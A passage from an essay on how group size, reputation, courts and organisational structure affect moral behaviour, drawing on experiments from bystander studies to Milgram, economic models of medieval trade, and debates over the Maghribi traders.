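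Many real public goods follow neither pattern exactly. Each additional person digging Hume's ditch helps a good deal at first and not at all once the ditch is finished. *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas II. Curvilinear effect* (Capraro and Barcelo, 2015) reports an experiment that reproduced this with 1,195 people in groups of 3 to 100. Each cooperator gave up 10 cents, but only the first ten raised everybody's payment, by 5 cents each. Cooperation rose by about 2 percentage points for each extra member up to a group size of 15, then fell by about 0.2 points per member. Capraro and Barcelo chose 15 as the turning point because cooperation peaked there, which makes both slopes look more certain than they are. The general shape agrees with field research in China's Wolong Nature Reserve, where households that monitored the reserve in groups of intermediate size put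 in the most effort.

These results count against the claim that people care less about doing right simply because the group is large. An earlier analysis that pooled 27 public goods experiments even found that group size had a modest positive effect on contributions, though the statistical support was weak. People do give less when each person gets little of the benefit or when their own contribution is unlikely to be needed. In the second case, someone who holds back may be right that their contribution isn't needed.

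### Bystanders in an emergency

In an emergency one helper is often enough, so each person present has reason to think that someone else will act. John Darley and Bibb Latané studied how this affects helping in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students in New York sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom about college life. One of the speakers, actually a recording, then seemed to have a seizure and begged for help. Of the students who thought they alone could hear it, 85 per cent went for help before the voice broke off, compared with 62 per cent of those who thought one other person was listening and 31 per cent of those who thought four others were.

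Darley and Latané explained this by diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act when others could also act. They thought the students who stayed in their rooms still cared about the victim, since many were visibly upset and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right.

For the person having the seizure, what matters is whether anybody comes. If n people each help with probability p, and each decides without regard to the others, the chance that at least one of them helps is

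1 − (1 − p)^n.

The chance that somebody helps the victim is 85 per cent with one bystander, 86 per cent with two who each help 62 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent with five who each help 31 per cent of the time. If every listener had been real, each student would have been almost two-thirds less likely to help in the group of five than alone, but the victim's chance of getting help would hardly have changed. In a larger crowd, the victim's chance can rise even though each person is less likely to help. If a lone passer-by would help 60 per cent of the time, but each person in a crowd of sixteen would help only 15 per cent of the time, somebody in the crowd would help 93 per cent of the time.

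Self-interested bystanders would do worse than this. Suppose each values the victim's rescue at 4 and would have to give up 1 to carry it out. A lone bystander helps, because he gains 3. With others present, he still gets 3 by helping, but he gets 4 if he waits and someone else helps. He is indifferent between helping and waiting when the chance that nobody else helps is one quarter. If all n bystanders reason like this and help with the same probability, the chance that no one helps is (1/4)^(n/(n − 1)). This is 6 per cent with two bystanders and 18 per cent with five, and it approaches 25 per cent in a very large crowd. In this model, which economists call the volunteer's dilemma, a victim is safer with fewer witnesses.

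Richard Philpot and colleagues, in *Would I be helped?* (2019), examined street-camera footage of 219 public disputes in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster in England. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten disputes, for example by stepping between the two sides, pulling someone away or gesturing to calm them down. Someone was more likely to intervene when more bystanders were present.

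The two studies are compatible, because Darley and Latané measured what each individual does and Philpot and colleagues measured whether the victim gets help. The settings also differ, since people in a street can see whether anyone else has stepped in, while the students could only guess. Philpot and colleagues did not control how many people were present, so the relation between crowd size and intervention is correlational. A busy street at midday may also differ from an empty one at night in how drunk the parties are and how dangerous it is to approach them. Footage of disputes can't show whether people would help as readily when the harm is silent or slow.

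### Conduct that few people see

If the lost-observation reading is right, people should behave badly toward strangers when nobody can hold them to account. Alain Cohn and colleagues tested something close to this in *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019). Their assistants took more than 17,000 wallets to the front desks of banks, hotels, museums, post offices and other public places in 355 cities across 40 countries. The assistants told an employee that they had found the wallet in the street and were in a hurry, then left it there. Each wallet was a transparent case containing a shopping list, a key and business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also held the equivalent of about 13 dollars.

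About 40 per cent of employees who received a wallet without money wrote to the owner, compared with 51 per cent of those whose wallet contained money. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tried a sum of about 94 dollars, and 72 per cent wrote. Most of the economists and members of the public asked to predict the results expected people to be less honest when they had more to gain.

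The researchers chose at random which wallets held money, so the money itself caused the difference in how often people wrote to the owner. Cohn and colleagues explain this effect by concern for the owner and by a reluctance to see oneself as a thief, which grows with the sum. To test whether concern for the owner played a part, they left the key out of some wallets. A key is valuable to the owner but not to the finder, and people wrote less often when it was missing. This concern for a stranger is moral motivation in the strict sense, and it counts against the idea that people stop being honest when no one is watching.

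However, the employees were at work, and receptionists may see handling lost property as part of their job. A later replication in China found that many people who never sent an email had kept the wallet safe for its owner, so failure to email is a poor measure of theft. Reporting rates varied greatly between countries, but these comparisons are correlational and may partly reflect how often people use email at work.

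Ge, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Large-scale cooperation driven by reputation, not fear of divine punishment*, compared public and private choices directly. They recruited 501 people in 17 places in north-western China, some in villages and small towns, mostly with a few hundred residents, and others in cities of more than 100,000. Nearly all the villagers had lived in the same place for over twenty years, while almost half of the city participants had been there for one to three years. Each person chose two of four recipients: two charities, a mosque and a Buddhist monastery. For each recipient, they received 10 yuan and decided how much of it to give, in view of anyone passing by. People gave the full amount 70.5 per cent of the time in the small communities and 56.7 per cent of the time in the cities.

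In a second game, the same people rolled a die inside a covered cup, where nobody else could see it, and reported the number. From one to five, a higher number let them keep more, up to the whole 10 yuan, while a six gave everything to the recipient. This time villagers and city-dwellers kept similar amounts. Ge and colleagues conclude that villagers give more in public because they care about their reputation, which fits the lost-observation reading well.

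Some details fit this explanation less well. The number of people watching made no detectable difference to what anyone gave. A single witness may be enough in a village where everyone talks, but the data don't show that. After adjustment for education, poverty and other differences, the gap between villages and cities was only about twice its standard error. The games also differ in more than privacy, since the first measures generosity and the second measures lying. With only 17 communities to compare, the second game could easily have missed a modest difference. It was also not wholly free of concerns about reputation. Players claimed to have rolled a four, worth 8 yuan, suspiciously often, but avoided claiming a five, perhaps because it would have looked greedy to the experimenter.

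Laboratory researchers can avoid the differences between villages and cities by randomly assigning people to play with or without a reputation. In *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes*, some players could choose partners based on the partners' past behavior. This greatly increased cooperation, partly because people expected more of it from one another, and the increase was similar in smaller and larger groups. The players could see accurate records, which strangers in a city usually can't. Reputation therefore seems to work in larger groups if someone supplies the information, at least at the sizes a laboratory can test.

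### Fairness in fifteen populations

This leaves open whether people in small communities treat outsiders as well as they treat each other. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich et al., 2010) reports on three games played by 2,148 people in fifteen populations, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, herders in Kenya, villagers in Fiji and wage workers in Missouri. The stake was a day's local wage, and nobody knew who their partner was.

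In the dictator game, one player divides the money and the other has to accept the division. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the offer, in which case neither gets anything. The third game adds an onlooker who has half as much money as the other two are dividing. If the stake is 100 dollars and the first player offers only 10, the onlooker can spend 10 of his own 50 dollars to take 30 away from the first player, which a purely selfish onlooker would never do.

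Average offers in the dictator game ranged from 26 to 47 per cent of the stake. They were higher where people depended more on markets, which the researchers measured by the share of its calories that a household bought rather than grew, hunted or caught. An increase of 20 percentage points in that share was associated with offers about 2 to 3.4 points higher, depending on the game. Community size did not reliably predict offers. *The ‘spiteful’ origins of human cooperation* (Marlowe, Berbesque and colleagues, 2010), however, found lower dictator offers in smaller societies. Small societies tend to trade less, so the two results may reflect the same pattern.

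Either way, the people who lived in the smallest and closest groups were not the ones who treated anonymous partners most generously. The narrow-circle reading predicts this, because foragers' habit of sharing food within their camp doesn't automatically extend to outsiders. Similarly, even if Smith's labourer behaved well in his village, he might not have dealt fairly with a stranger who came there to trade.

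The link between markets and fairness is a correlation, although it held up after Henrich and colleagues adjusted for age, education, income, wealth and other factors. Trade may teach people to be fair to strangers, people who are already fair may find it easier to trade, or something else, such as a government that keeps the roads safe, may encourage both. Two populations in New Guinea, the Au and the Sursurunga, made fairly generous offers despite having little involvement in markets. The researchers chose cash for the games because people associate it with market dealings. Someone who buys food every day may know a rule about splitting money with strangers that a forager has never needed, without caring about strangers any more than the forager does.

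Punishment followed a different pattern. In the two games that allowed it, people in larger communities were more willing to pay to punish a low offer. The statistical model predicted that the most common response would be to accept any offer in a community of 50 people and to punish any offer below an equal split in one of 5,000. *More 'altruistic' punishment in larger societies* (Marlowe, Berbesque and colleagues, 2008) reported the same relation for the onlooker game in twelve societies. The two papers draw on the same research project, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

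Henrich and colleagues interpret this to mean that once a community is too big for gossip to enforce its norms, its members have to punish people who have done them no personal harm. Marlowe and colleagues later found that people in smaller societies were just as ready as those in larger ones to punish someone who had treated them badly, but less ready to act for a third person. The theory fits the evidence, but the evidence is correlational and comes mainly from villages, the largest of which had about 4,600 people. The one big city in the sample was Accra, the capital of Ghana, with some two million residents. Henrich and colleagues left it out of the analysis of community size because the participants there came from small firms. In Marlowe and colleagues' figures, onlookers in Accra were less inclined to punish than the Gusii of Kenya, who live in communities of a few thousand, so there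 is little reason to think that willingness to punish keeps growing once a village has become a city.

People may be less willing to punish strangers outside a game, where a player who punishes an anonymous partner can't be hit in return. Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016), in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, observed how people in public places responded when a stranger broke a norm. People did not punish serious violations any more than minor ones, either by confronting the offender or by refusing to help him later. They worried more about retaliation when the violation was worse. If this is typical, passers-by may enforce minor norms but can't be relied on to punish serious violations.

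### Where regard for strangers comes from

If some societies treat strangers better than others do, the way they organise families may be one reason. In *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems* (2019), the economist Benjamin Enke used anthropologists' records to measure how tightly extended families had once bound people together in different societies, and compared this with their descendants' moral attitudes. Where kinship had been tight, people tended to stress loyalty to the group, and shame and revenge enforced its rules. Where it had been loose, they were more likely to apply the same moral rules to everyone, to feel guilt, and to punish on behalf of others. Guilt would be more useful than shame among strangers, because people can feel it when no one is watching.

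Jonathan Schulz and colleagues proposed a historical cause for differences in how populations treat strangers in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (2019). The medieval Western Church forbade marriage between cousins, often even distant ones, which made it harder for clans to hold together. Populations that had spent more centuries under the Church had weaker kinship ties and showed more trust and fairness toward strangers. The same pattern appeared within countries. In Italy, for example, provinces with more cousin marriage had lower rates of blood donation.

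Comparisons within a country rule out some alternative explanations, such as differences in national law. But nobody assigned the Church to regions at random, and it may have lasted longest in places that already had more trade or better government, which could have produced the same attitudes. Both studies rely on correlations across centuries. They suggest that institutions can widen the narrow circle, but they can't prove that the Church did.

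Religion might also have worked through belief. On one theory, people in large societies behave well because they think a god is watching them and will punish wrongdoing. This god would replace the neighbours Smith's labourer left behind. In *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (*Nature*, 2019), Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues used a database of past societies to test which came first, and reported that such gods usually appeared after a society had become large and complex. ZME Science quoted Whitehouse as saying the data strongly contradicted the theory.

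Other researchers then found that the result no longer held when they handled gaps in the record differently. Most of the entries on moralising gods had no evidence either way, and the original analysis had counted these as showing that there were no such gods. Early societies without writing leave few traces of their beliefs, so this made belief in moralising gods seem to begin late. Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the paper in 2021 and later published a revised analysis, which again found that these beliefs followed the growth of complex societies. The retraction removes one argument against the theory but does not establish the theory. *Gods are watching and so what?* notes that other databases also link moralising gods to larger societies, but that these too have missing entries and unrepresentative samples.

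Experiments with living believers avoid the gaps in the historical record. In *Moralizing gods, impartiality and religious parochialism across 15 societies* (2019), Lang, Purzycki and colleagues had people divide money between recipients at different distances. The narrow-circle reading calls for this kind of comparison, in which the beneficiaries vary. People who saw their gods as watchful and punishing favoured their own community less and shared more with distant members of the same religion. The effect on people of other religions varied from place to place. In Ge and colleagues' study, by contrast, belief in divine punishment did not predict either giving or honesty, but people who took part in more public religious activity gave more. Worshippers who meet regularly can also watch each other and talk, as in Smith's sects, so a congregation could encourage generosity whatever its members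 believe about punishment.

Henrich and colleagues found higher offers among Christians and Muslims than among people who followed local religions or had no religion, but the difference disappeared when they compared people only within the same continent. They called any conclusion about religion tentative. All of these findings about belief are also correlational, because researchers can't assign people's religious beliefs.

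Experiments can briefly place people under different institutions. In *Habits of Virtue* (2016), Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand had some participants play a series of prisoner's dilemmas in which each pair was likely to meet again, so cooperation paid. Others played with partners they would probably never meet again, so cooperation didn't pay. Everyone then played new games once, with anonymous partners and no chance of a reward for being kind. Participants from the setting where cooperation paid were more generous and trusting in these games. They had kept the habit of cooperating even though it now cost them money.

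In *From good institutions to generous citizens* (2017), Michael Stagnaro and colleagues had participants play a public goods game either with or without a central authority that penalised people who gave too little. Participants then played a dictator game, in which no one could penalise them. Those who had played under the authority gave more, but they were no more willing than the others to punish selfishness themselves.

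Because the researchers assigned people to the two conditions at random, these results are causal. They suggest that an institution can create motives as well as make up for missing ones, which was roughly Aristotle's view of the legislator. They don't show how long the effect lasts, because the second game followed the first within minutes. The habit may be gone by the next morning, although decades under a reliable court could have a much larger effect than a short game.

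Penalties can also weaken moral motives, and the effect may depend on what people think the punisher wants. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, Alam and Rai (2025) paid onlookers to punish selfish players. The punished players then contributed less to others. Alam and Rai argue that an offender normally learns from punishment that he has broken a norm others care about, but when the punisher profits, the offender can suspect that he did it for the money. The groups in their experiments did not notice this and responded by rewarding harsher punishment, which reduced cooperation further and left everyone worse off.

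## How records and courts replace personal acquaintance

In the earlier example of a town of 10,000, a resident knows too few people's records for ordinary honesty to be worthwhile under the rule q > c/b. But if someone else keeps a list of cheats and lets him consult it before each deal, he doesn't need a better memory.

*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) explains how such a list could keep traders honest without police. Its examples are the law merchant, a body of commercial rules that medieval traders developed for themselves, and the trade fairs of Champagne, in what is now north-eastern France. A merchant could sell bad cloth at a fair and leave before anyone noticed, and a judge there could do little to him once he was home.

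### A judge who keeps a list

In the model, merchants meet a new partner each round, and nobody else sees what happens between them. Self-interested merchants would always cheat, because nothing they did would affect how later partners treated them.

Milgrom and colleagues then add a judge. Before trading, each merchant can pay the judge a fee to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him. Either merchant can then cheat in the trade. A victim can complain, at some expense, but only if he paid for the search beforehand. The judge investigates, always reaches the right answer, and orders the cheat to pay damages. Nobody can force the cheat to pay, but if he refuses, the judge adds his name to a list of merchants with unpaid judgments. Merchants won't deal with anyone on the list, or with anyone who hasn't consulted it.

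Suppose each merchant makes 10 coins from an honest exchange, while a cheat makes 30 and costs his victim 20. The search fee is 2, complaining costs 5, and damages are 25. A coin from the next exchange is worth 0.8 of a coin today. An honest merchant earns 8 coins per exchange after the fee, so his future trade is worth 8 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 32 coins today.

| What the merchant does | Gain now | Value of later trade | Total |
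|---|---|---|---|
| Deals honestly | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Cheats and pays damages | 3 | 32 | 35 |
| Cheats and refuses to pay | 28 | 0 | 28 |

Honesty is the most profitable choice, and each of the other steps is profitable too. A merchant who skipped the search would save 2 coins but lose the 10 he could have made, because his partner would refuse to trade. A victim spends 5 coins on a complaint because he expects to receive 25. A cheat pays the 25 because his future trade is worth 32. None of them has to know or like the others, or expect to see them again.

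If the profit from an honest exchange is 1, the general condition is

(1 − Q)δ / (1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)].

Here Q is the search fee, δ is the present value of a coin from the next exchange, α is what a cheat makes, C is the cost of complaining, and f(J) is what it costs a cheat to pay damages of J. In the example, damages have to be between 20 and 32 coins. If they were lower, a merchant could cheat, pay the damages and still profit. A cheat facing higher damages would rather give up trading than pay, so his victim would expect nothing and wouldn't complain, and the cheat's name would never reach the list. Merchants who trade too rarely can't sustain the system. If a coin from the next exchange were worth only 0.6 today, future trade would be worth 12 coins, which is less than the smallest damages that deter cheating.

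The system can still work under harsh conditions. In an example from Milgrom and colleagues, cheating earns seven times the honest profit, the search fee takes a third of the honest profit, a complaint costs three times the honest profit, and half of any payment is lost on the way to the victim. Merchants deal honestly even then if the discount factor δ is at least 0.9. The judge also needs to remember very little, because a cheat who has paid his damages looks the same on the list as someone who never cheated.

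### When the judge takes bribes

A dishonest judge could threaten to report a false judgment against an honest merchant unless the merchant paid him. Milgrom and colleagues show that the merchant may do better to refuse, if he expects anyone who pays once to face the same demand every time. A merchant who paid would have no future profits to protect, so he would cheat his next partner, make 28 coins less the bribe, and earn nothing afterwards. A merchant who refused would miss one exchange but keep his later trade, which is worth 32 coins. The judge would then get no bribe and lose his fee.

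Bribes from guilty merchants are harder to prevent. If the judge hid the name of a merchant on the list, that merchant could make 28 coins from one more victim and offer the judge 14 of them. The judge would receive at most 4 coins in fees from the same exchange. Milgrom and colleagues thought this was probably the hardest kind of corruption to deter, and they did not model it.

The history is also disputed. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, argue that the judges at the fairs were officials appointed by the counts of Champagne, not private judges. By the 1260s these officials, called fair-wardens, could fine merchants, confiscate their goods and imprison them. Merchants could appeal to higher courts, as a Genoese merchant did in Paris in 1306. Milgrom and colleagues had also written that entry to the fairs was controlled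 and cheats were jailed, which fits poorly with a model in which nobody can force a cheat to pay. The Champagne fairs are therefore weak evidence that a list ever worked without force, though the model shows that one can.

If a court can seize a cheat's goods, merchants also no longer have to look each other up before every deal. Milgrom and colleagues suggest that this helps to explain why state courts eventually replaced the law merchant. Masten and Prüfer (2011), in *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions*, offer a different explanation. A community can punish a cheat only by withholding future trade, so the threat fails when cheating on a single deal gains more than that trade is worth. A court can impose a larger penalty, but its officials usually know less about the trade than the merchants do and find it harder to tell whether anyone broke a promise. On their account,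 cheaper and safer shipping first strengthened community enforcement by making future trade more valuable, and later undermined it by raising the gain from cheating.

Rulers who can punish cheats by seizing their goods can also seize the goods of honest merchants. The French crown took over Champagne in 1285, and in January 1297, during a conflict with Flanders, its officials arrested the Flemish merchants at one of the fairs and sold their goods. Edwards and Ogilvie report that tax revenue from five of the six fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296, an unusually good year, to 3,320 in 1298–9. They attribute the decline of the fairs largely to such royal policies.

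### The Maghribi and the Genoese

The economist Avner Greif compared two groups of medieval merchants who relied on agents to sell their goods overseas. An agent could run off with the goods or lie about the price they had fetched. One group, the Maghribi traders, were Jewish merchants who worked around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, Greif (1989) described them as a coalition held together by reputation. An agent who cheated one member could expect to lose the business of the others, including those he had never worked for.

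By contrast, twelfth-century Genoese merchants relied mainly on courts and on their own dealings with their agents, according to Greif (2012) in *The Maghribi traders*. He attributes the difference partly to culture, describing the Maghribis as collectivist and the Genoese as individualist. He also thinks this difference mattered for centuries afterwards, because European merchants who could not depend on a coalition had more reason to develop laws and organisations that let strangers trade.

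Greif's evidence comes mostly from letters in the Geniza, a store of old papers in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo. In one case, people accused Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, of embezzling another Maghribi's money. Greif reports that merchants as far away as Sicily stopped using him as an agent. Abūn complained in a letter that nobody had been "repudiated as much as I have been".

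In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie reply that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. They argue that the Maghribis used courts to enforce agreements with their agents, much as European merchants did. They accept that some traders belonged to a network of trusted associates who helped enforce agreements informally. But they argue that Abūn's accusers had spoken against him in a court of law, so the damage to his reputation only supplemented a legal process.

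Greif answers that they misread a translation. The word in the original letter is *majlis*, which can mean almost any place where people gather, including a reception hall. He also checked the sources they cite for frequent lawsuits between merchants and agents, and found only four such disputes in Jewish courts and none in Muslim ones. Their footnotes cite one of these cases thirteen times, in nine different forms. He adds that he never denied the Maghribis used courts, which settled some debts, registered agreements and made misconduct public.

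The count is a good answer to the claim that the evidence shows many lawsuits, but it doesn't prove that lawsuits were rare. Greif says Edwards and Ogilvie now argue that the surviving papers are too unrepresentative to measure how much the courts mattered. They may be right, since people left papers in the synagogue unsystematically. If so, the same papers can't establish that the Maghribis relied on courts as heavily as the Genoese. The evidence that some enforcement was informal is fairly strong, but how much was informal remains uncertain.

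Abūn's case also shows a weakness of reputation that the judge's list avoids. The historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, says that Abūn cleared his name but had little success in keeping or rebuilding his network of associates. In the law-merchant model, a guilty merchant who pays his damages can trade again the next day. Merchants who rely on letters and rumour have no agreed way to close a case, so an innocent merchant can suffer for longer than a convicted one who has paid damages.

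### Paying for a public record

Judges have to be paid, while gossip is free or nearly so. Kessinger and Plotkin (2024), who helped develop the earlier model of groups that gossip, asked how much a population would pay for a shared record. In *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation*, they imagine a tax-funded institution that can only announce who is in good standing and can't fine or reward anyone.

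In a model with a strict norm, people get a bad name for helping a cheat. If everyone relies on private opinion, people disagree so often that half the population thinks well of any given person, however that person behaves. Cooperation then collapses because helping earns nobody a better name. A single public judge restores cooperation by giving everyone the same opinion.

Suppose helping costs 1 and gives the recipient 4, and the judge gets one assessment in ten wrong. People in a cooperative population then help each other 90 per cent of the time and gain an average of 2.7 each per round. Without the judge they would gain nothing, so they would rationally pay a tax of up to 2.7 each per round to fund it.

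They would pay much less if gossip already worked within smaller groups. In the earlier two-group example, a public judge who ended the disagreements would add only 0.22 per exchange, compared with 0.93 in a population with no cooperation. Paying for a common record therefore makes most sense when people belong to many separate groups, often deal with outsiders and gain a lot from doing so. The institution would probably be worth less under the more forgiving norm.

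People also have to pay the tax, so in the model the institution checks for evaders and gives those it catches a bad reputation. Someone who otherwise behaves well gains nothing by evading if the chance of being caught is greater than the tax as a share of the most that people would pay. If the tax is 30 per cent of that maximum, for example, the institution has to catch more than 30 per cent of evaders each round.

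Corruption depends on the judge's salary and on how often he is audited. A corrupt judge who is caught keeps the bribe but loses his job and that round's salary, so he will take any bribe larger than his salary multiplied by the chance of being caught. Suppose that 1,000 people each pay a tax of 0.27, which makes his salary 270, and that auditors have a 3 in 1,000 chance of catching him in any round. He will then accept a bribe of just over 0.81. Someone who never helps, evades the tax and pays this bribe every round makes about 3.19, while an honest taxpayer makes 2.43, so bribery spreads and cooperation fails.

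If the tax triples, the judge's salary rises to 810 and the smallest bribe he will accept rises to 2.43. The briber now makes about 1.57 and the honest taxpayer 1.89, so bribery is no longer profitable, even though the auditors are no more vigilant. Since badly paid judges are cheaper to bribe, good gossip can weaken the public record by making people less willing to fund it.

Higher taxes don't always help. Some cheats might bribe the judge only after he catches them evading tax. If he seldom catches anyone, these cheats seldom pay a bribe, and a higher tax mainly hurts honest people. The model also assumes that auditors are honest, so Hume's difficulty about who can question the magistrates now applies to the auditors.

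### Groups that answer for their members

People who can't use a public court sometimes track the reputations of groups instead of individuals. The political economist David Skarbek studied an example in *The Social Order of the Underworld* (2014), a book about prison gangs in California. Prisoners lend each other money and trade drugs, but they can't take an unpaid drug debt to court. When prison populations were small, prisoners relied largely on an informal code and shunned or attacked those who broke it. As the prisons filled up, prisoners could no longer keep track of one another's reputations, and gangs took over much of the enforcement.

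A prison gang answers for its members, much like the groups in Benson's proposal for linking small communities. If a member fails to pay a debt to an outsider, his gang may pay it, make him work it off or beat him. In California the gangs have also largely divided prisoners by race.

California's prisoners changed in other ways as their numbers grew, so the timing alone doesn't prove that size produced the gangs. Skarbek's comparison of prison systems in *The Puzzle of Prison Order* (2020) gives the explanation more support. In England, for instance, many prisoners already know each other or share acquaintances from outside, and gangs have had much less control over prison life there.

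Medieval officials also put pressure on groups. Edwards and Ogilvie report that when a toll-keeper in Artois imprisoned a merchant on his way to the Champagne fairs in the 1280s, the fair-wardens threatened to exclude all citizens of Artois. Such threats give innocent people a reason to control the guilty, but carrying them out punishes people for acts they may have been unable to prevent.

### Names that are costly to discard

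A list of cheats is useful only if a cheat can't easily return under another name. In the example above, a merchant who cheated, refused to pay and came back with a clean record would make 28 coins at once and keep future trade worth 32, for a total of 60, compared with the 40 he could make honestly. A new name has to cost at least as much as the damages, or a cheat will buy one instead of paying them. The judge can't solve this by lowering the damages below 20, because cheating would then be profitable even for merchants who kept their names.

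Milgrom and colleagues describe a version of this problem at medieval fairs. A merchant could make one profitable swindle at a small fair and then return to Champagne, still in good standing. The two fairs didn't share a list of cheats, so he didn't need a false name.

Tracing an act requires linking it to a name, and linking that name to a person or organisation that can't easily escape it. A seal on a contract supplied the first link. In 1213, merchants from Cambrai ran up a debt to merchants from Bologna at the fair in Provins. A court in Cambrai settled the dispute in 1230, after town councillors confirmed that the seal on the contract was genuine. The debtors' home town supplied the second link, since a merchant could leave a fair much more easily than he could abandon his house, family and business.

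Online traders often have no such home town, and AI agents may have even less to tie them to a name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, analyses what happens when anyone can freely take a new name. Other traders can't tell an honest newcomer from a cheat who has just discarded his old name, so they distrust every newcomer until he has built up a good record. This deters cheats from starting again, but honest newcomers have to go through the same period of distrust.

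An entry fee would also discourage people from changing names, but it would keep out some honest people who couldn't afford it. Friedman and Resnick proposed that a trusted body could instead give each person a single pseudonym for a particular setting, using cryptography so that not even the issuer could connect the pseudonym to the person. Other traders would see everything someone had done under that name without learning who they were, and a cheat couldn't get a new name to replace it.

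## How responsibility is lost inside large organisations

A medieval merchant who sold bad cloth had usually made the decision himself, so the court knew whom to question once a seal linked him to the sale. A modern company may put its name on everything it sells, but hundreds of employees have each contributed a drawing, a signature or an hour's work to its products. Customers can suffer serious harm that none of those employees intended or would have inflicted alone.

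### Divided work

At a hypothetical insurer, one employee lengthens the claims form, another shortens the deadline for returning it, and a third tells staff to reject incomplete forms without phoning the customer. Each change saves a little money and seems harmless, but together they stop many elderly customers from claiming what the insurer owes them. Any of the three employees would probably have refused if a manager had asked them to cheat the elderly, but nobody had to decide whether to do so.

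In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described the difficulty of blaming anyone for an outcome that many people contributed to, which he called the problem of many hands. He wrote about governments, where people usually respond by blaming either whoever is in charge or everybody together, and he thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. Volkswagen is a corporate example of blaming whoever is in charge. When its cheating on emissions tests came to light in 2015, the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, quickly resigned. Quartz's *When a company does something wrong* noted that he accepted responsibility but denied wrongdoing. The public therefore learned very little from his statement about who had done what.

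Dividing up work can make people feel less responsible for the result, and it can also make it hard for an investigator to establish afterwards who was responsible. The first effect is diffusion of responsibility, which Darley and Latané used to explain why bystanders stayed silent. The second is the problem of many hands. For example, an employee who lengthens a claim form may feel hardly any responsibility for the claims that go unpaid as a result, and an investigator may be unable to say how much responsibility she had.

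### Distance from the person harmed

Office workers also rarely meet the people their decisions affect. The best-known evidence on whether this matters comes from studies the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale in the early 1960s. An experimenter told participants to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer, rising in steps from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake, but participants did not know this.

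Macmillan's *Results for Some of Milgram's Experimental Conditions* reports that 65 per cent of participants went all the way to 450 volts when the learner was in another room and they could hear him only when he pounded on the wall. The figure was 62.5 per cent when they could also hear his protests, and 40 per cent when he was in the same room. It fell to 30 per cent when participants had to hold his hand against the shock plate, according to Miller (2014).

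Hearing the protests made almost no difference. Participants in the other room could tell that they were hurting someone, so distance can't have worked simply by hiding the harm from them.

In the variant most like office work, the participant helped to run the session while somebody else gave the shocks, and 92.5 per cent of participants continued to the end. Most conditions had forty participants, so that is 37 people, compared with 26 when participants gave the shocks themselves.

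These comparisons are weaker than they look, partly because Milgram did not assign people to the conditions at random. For that reason, Macmillan's *Obedience to Authority*, a textbook chapter, calls the studies demonstrations rather than experiments. The psychologist Tomasz Grzyb pointed out in Medical Xpress (2024) that Milgram also ran the proximity conditions at different times and used only men. Grzyb's team varied the spatial arrangement in a single experiment and found that people obeyed more when the authority was physically close. That finding concerns distance from the person giving orders, so it doesn't settle how much distance from the victim matters.

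*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined data from 21 of Milgram's conditions, with 740 participants. Most refused at some point, and 43.6 per cent continued to the maximum shock. The participant's distance from the learner, the experimenter's distance from the participant and the indirectness of the participant's role all helped to predict who continued. Pooling the data gives a steadier estimate but doesn't make up for the lack of random assignment.

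Milgram argued that people under orders enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of somebody else's will. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* (2018) describes this explanation as increasingly unconvincing. Other researchers have suggested that participants were embarrassed to defy the experimenter openly, had no time to think, or found it hard to stop something they had already begun. The last explanation applies easily to a company. A participant who has just given a 150-volt shock has no obvious reason to refuse at 165, and an accountant who approved a slightly optimistic estimate last quarter may find it awkward to reject a slightly more optimistic one now.

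Scholars who examined Milgram's archives found that participants were more distressed than he reported. The finding is a serious ethical criticism of the studies, and it also suggests that many of those who obeyed still cared about the learner.

### How people excuse themselves

The psychologist Albert Bandura tried to explain how people can keep their moral standards and still act against them. He thought people normally avoid doing wrong because they expect to feel guilty. He called the ways they prevent this guilt "moral disengagement".

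Some of these ways change how people see the act. They can justify it by a good cause, give it a harmless name or compare it with something worse. They can make their own part seem smaller by pointing to the boss who ordered it or the colleagues who helped. They can ignore or play down the damage, and they can think less of the victims by treating them as less than human or blaming them for what happened. The insurer's staff might say that they were "streamlining" claims, that head office wanted it, and that customers ought to read the instructions.

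In a 1975 experiment, Bandura and two colleagues had students choose how strong a shock to give a group of people, who in fact received none. Students chose stronger shocks when they overheard someone describe the group in degrading terms, and when they believed their choice would be averaged with other students'. The researchers assigned both conditions at random, so these conditions caused the differences, although the setting was artificial.

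Evidence from real organisations is harder to interpret. Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo (2005) questioned staff at prisons that carried out executions. The prisons divided the work into small tasks, so one guard might be responsible for strapping down a single limb. Staff who took part in executions showed more moral disengagement than those who counselled the families. They may have come to think this way through the work, but people who already did may also have been more likely to take the job, and those who didn't more likely to refuse it.

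If Bandura is right, people who do these things still have moral motivation, but it stops affecting what they do because they no longer see the act as wrong or as theirs. The weak-motive reading is instead that they care less.

### Letting someone else decide

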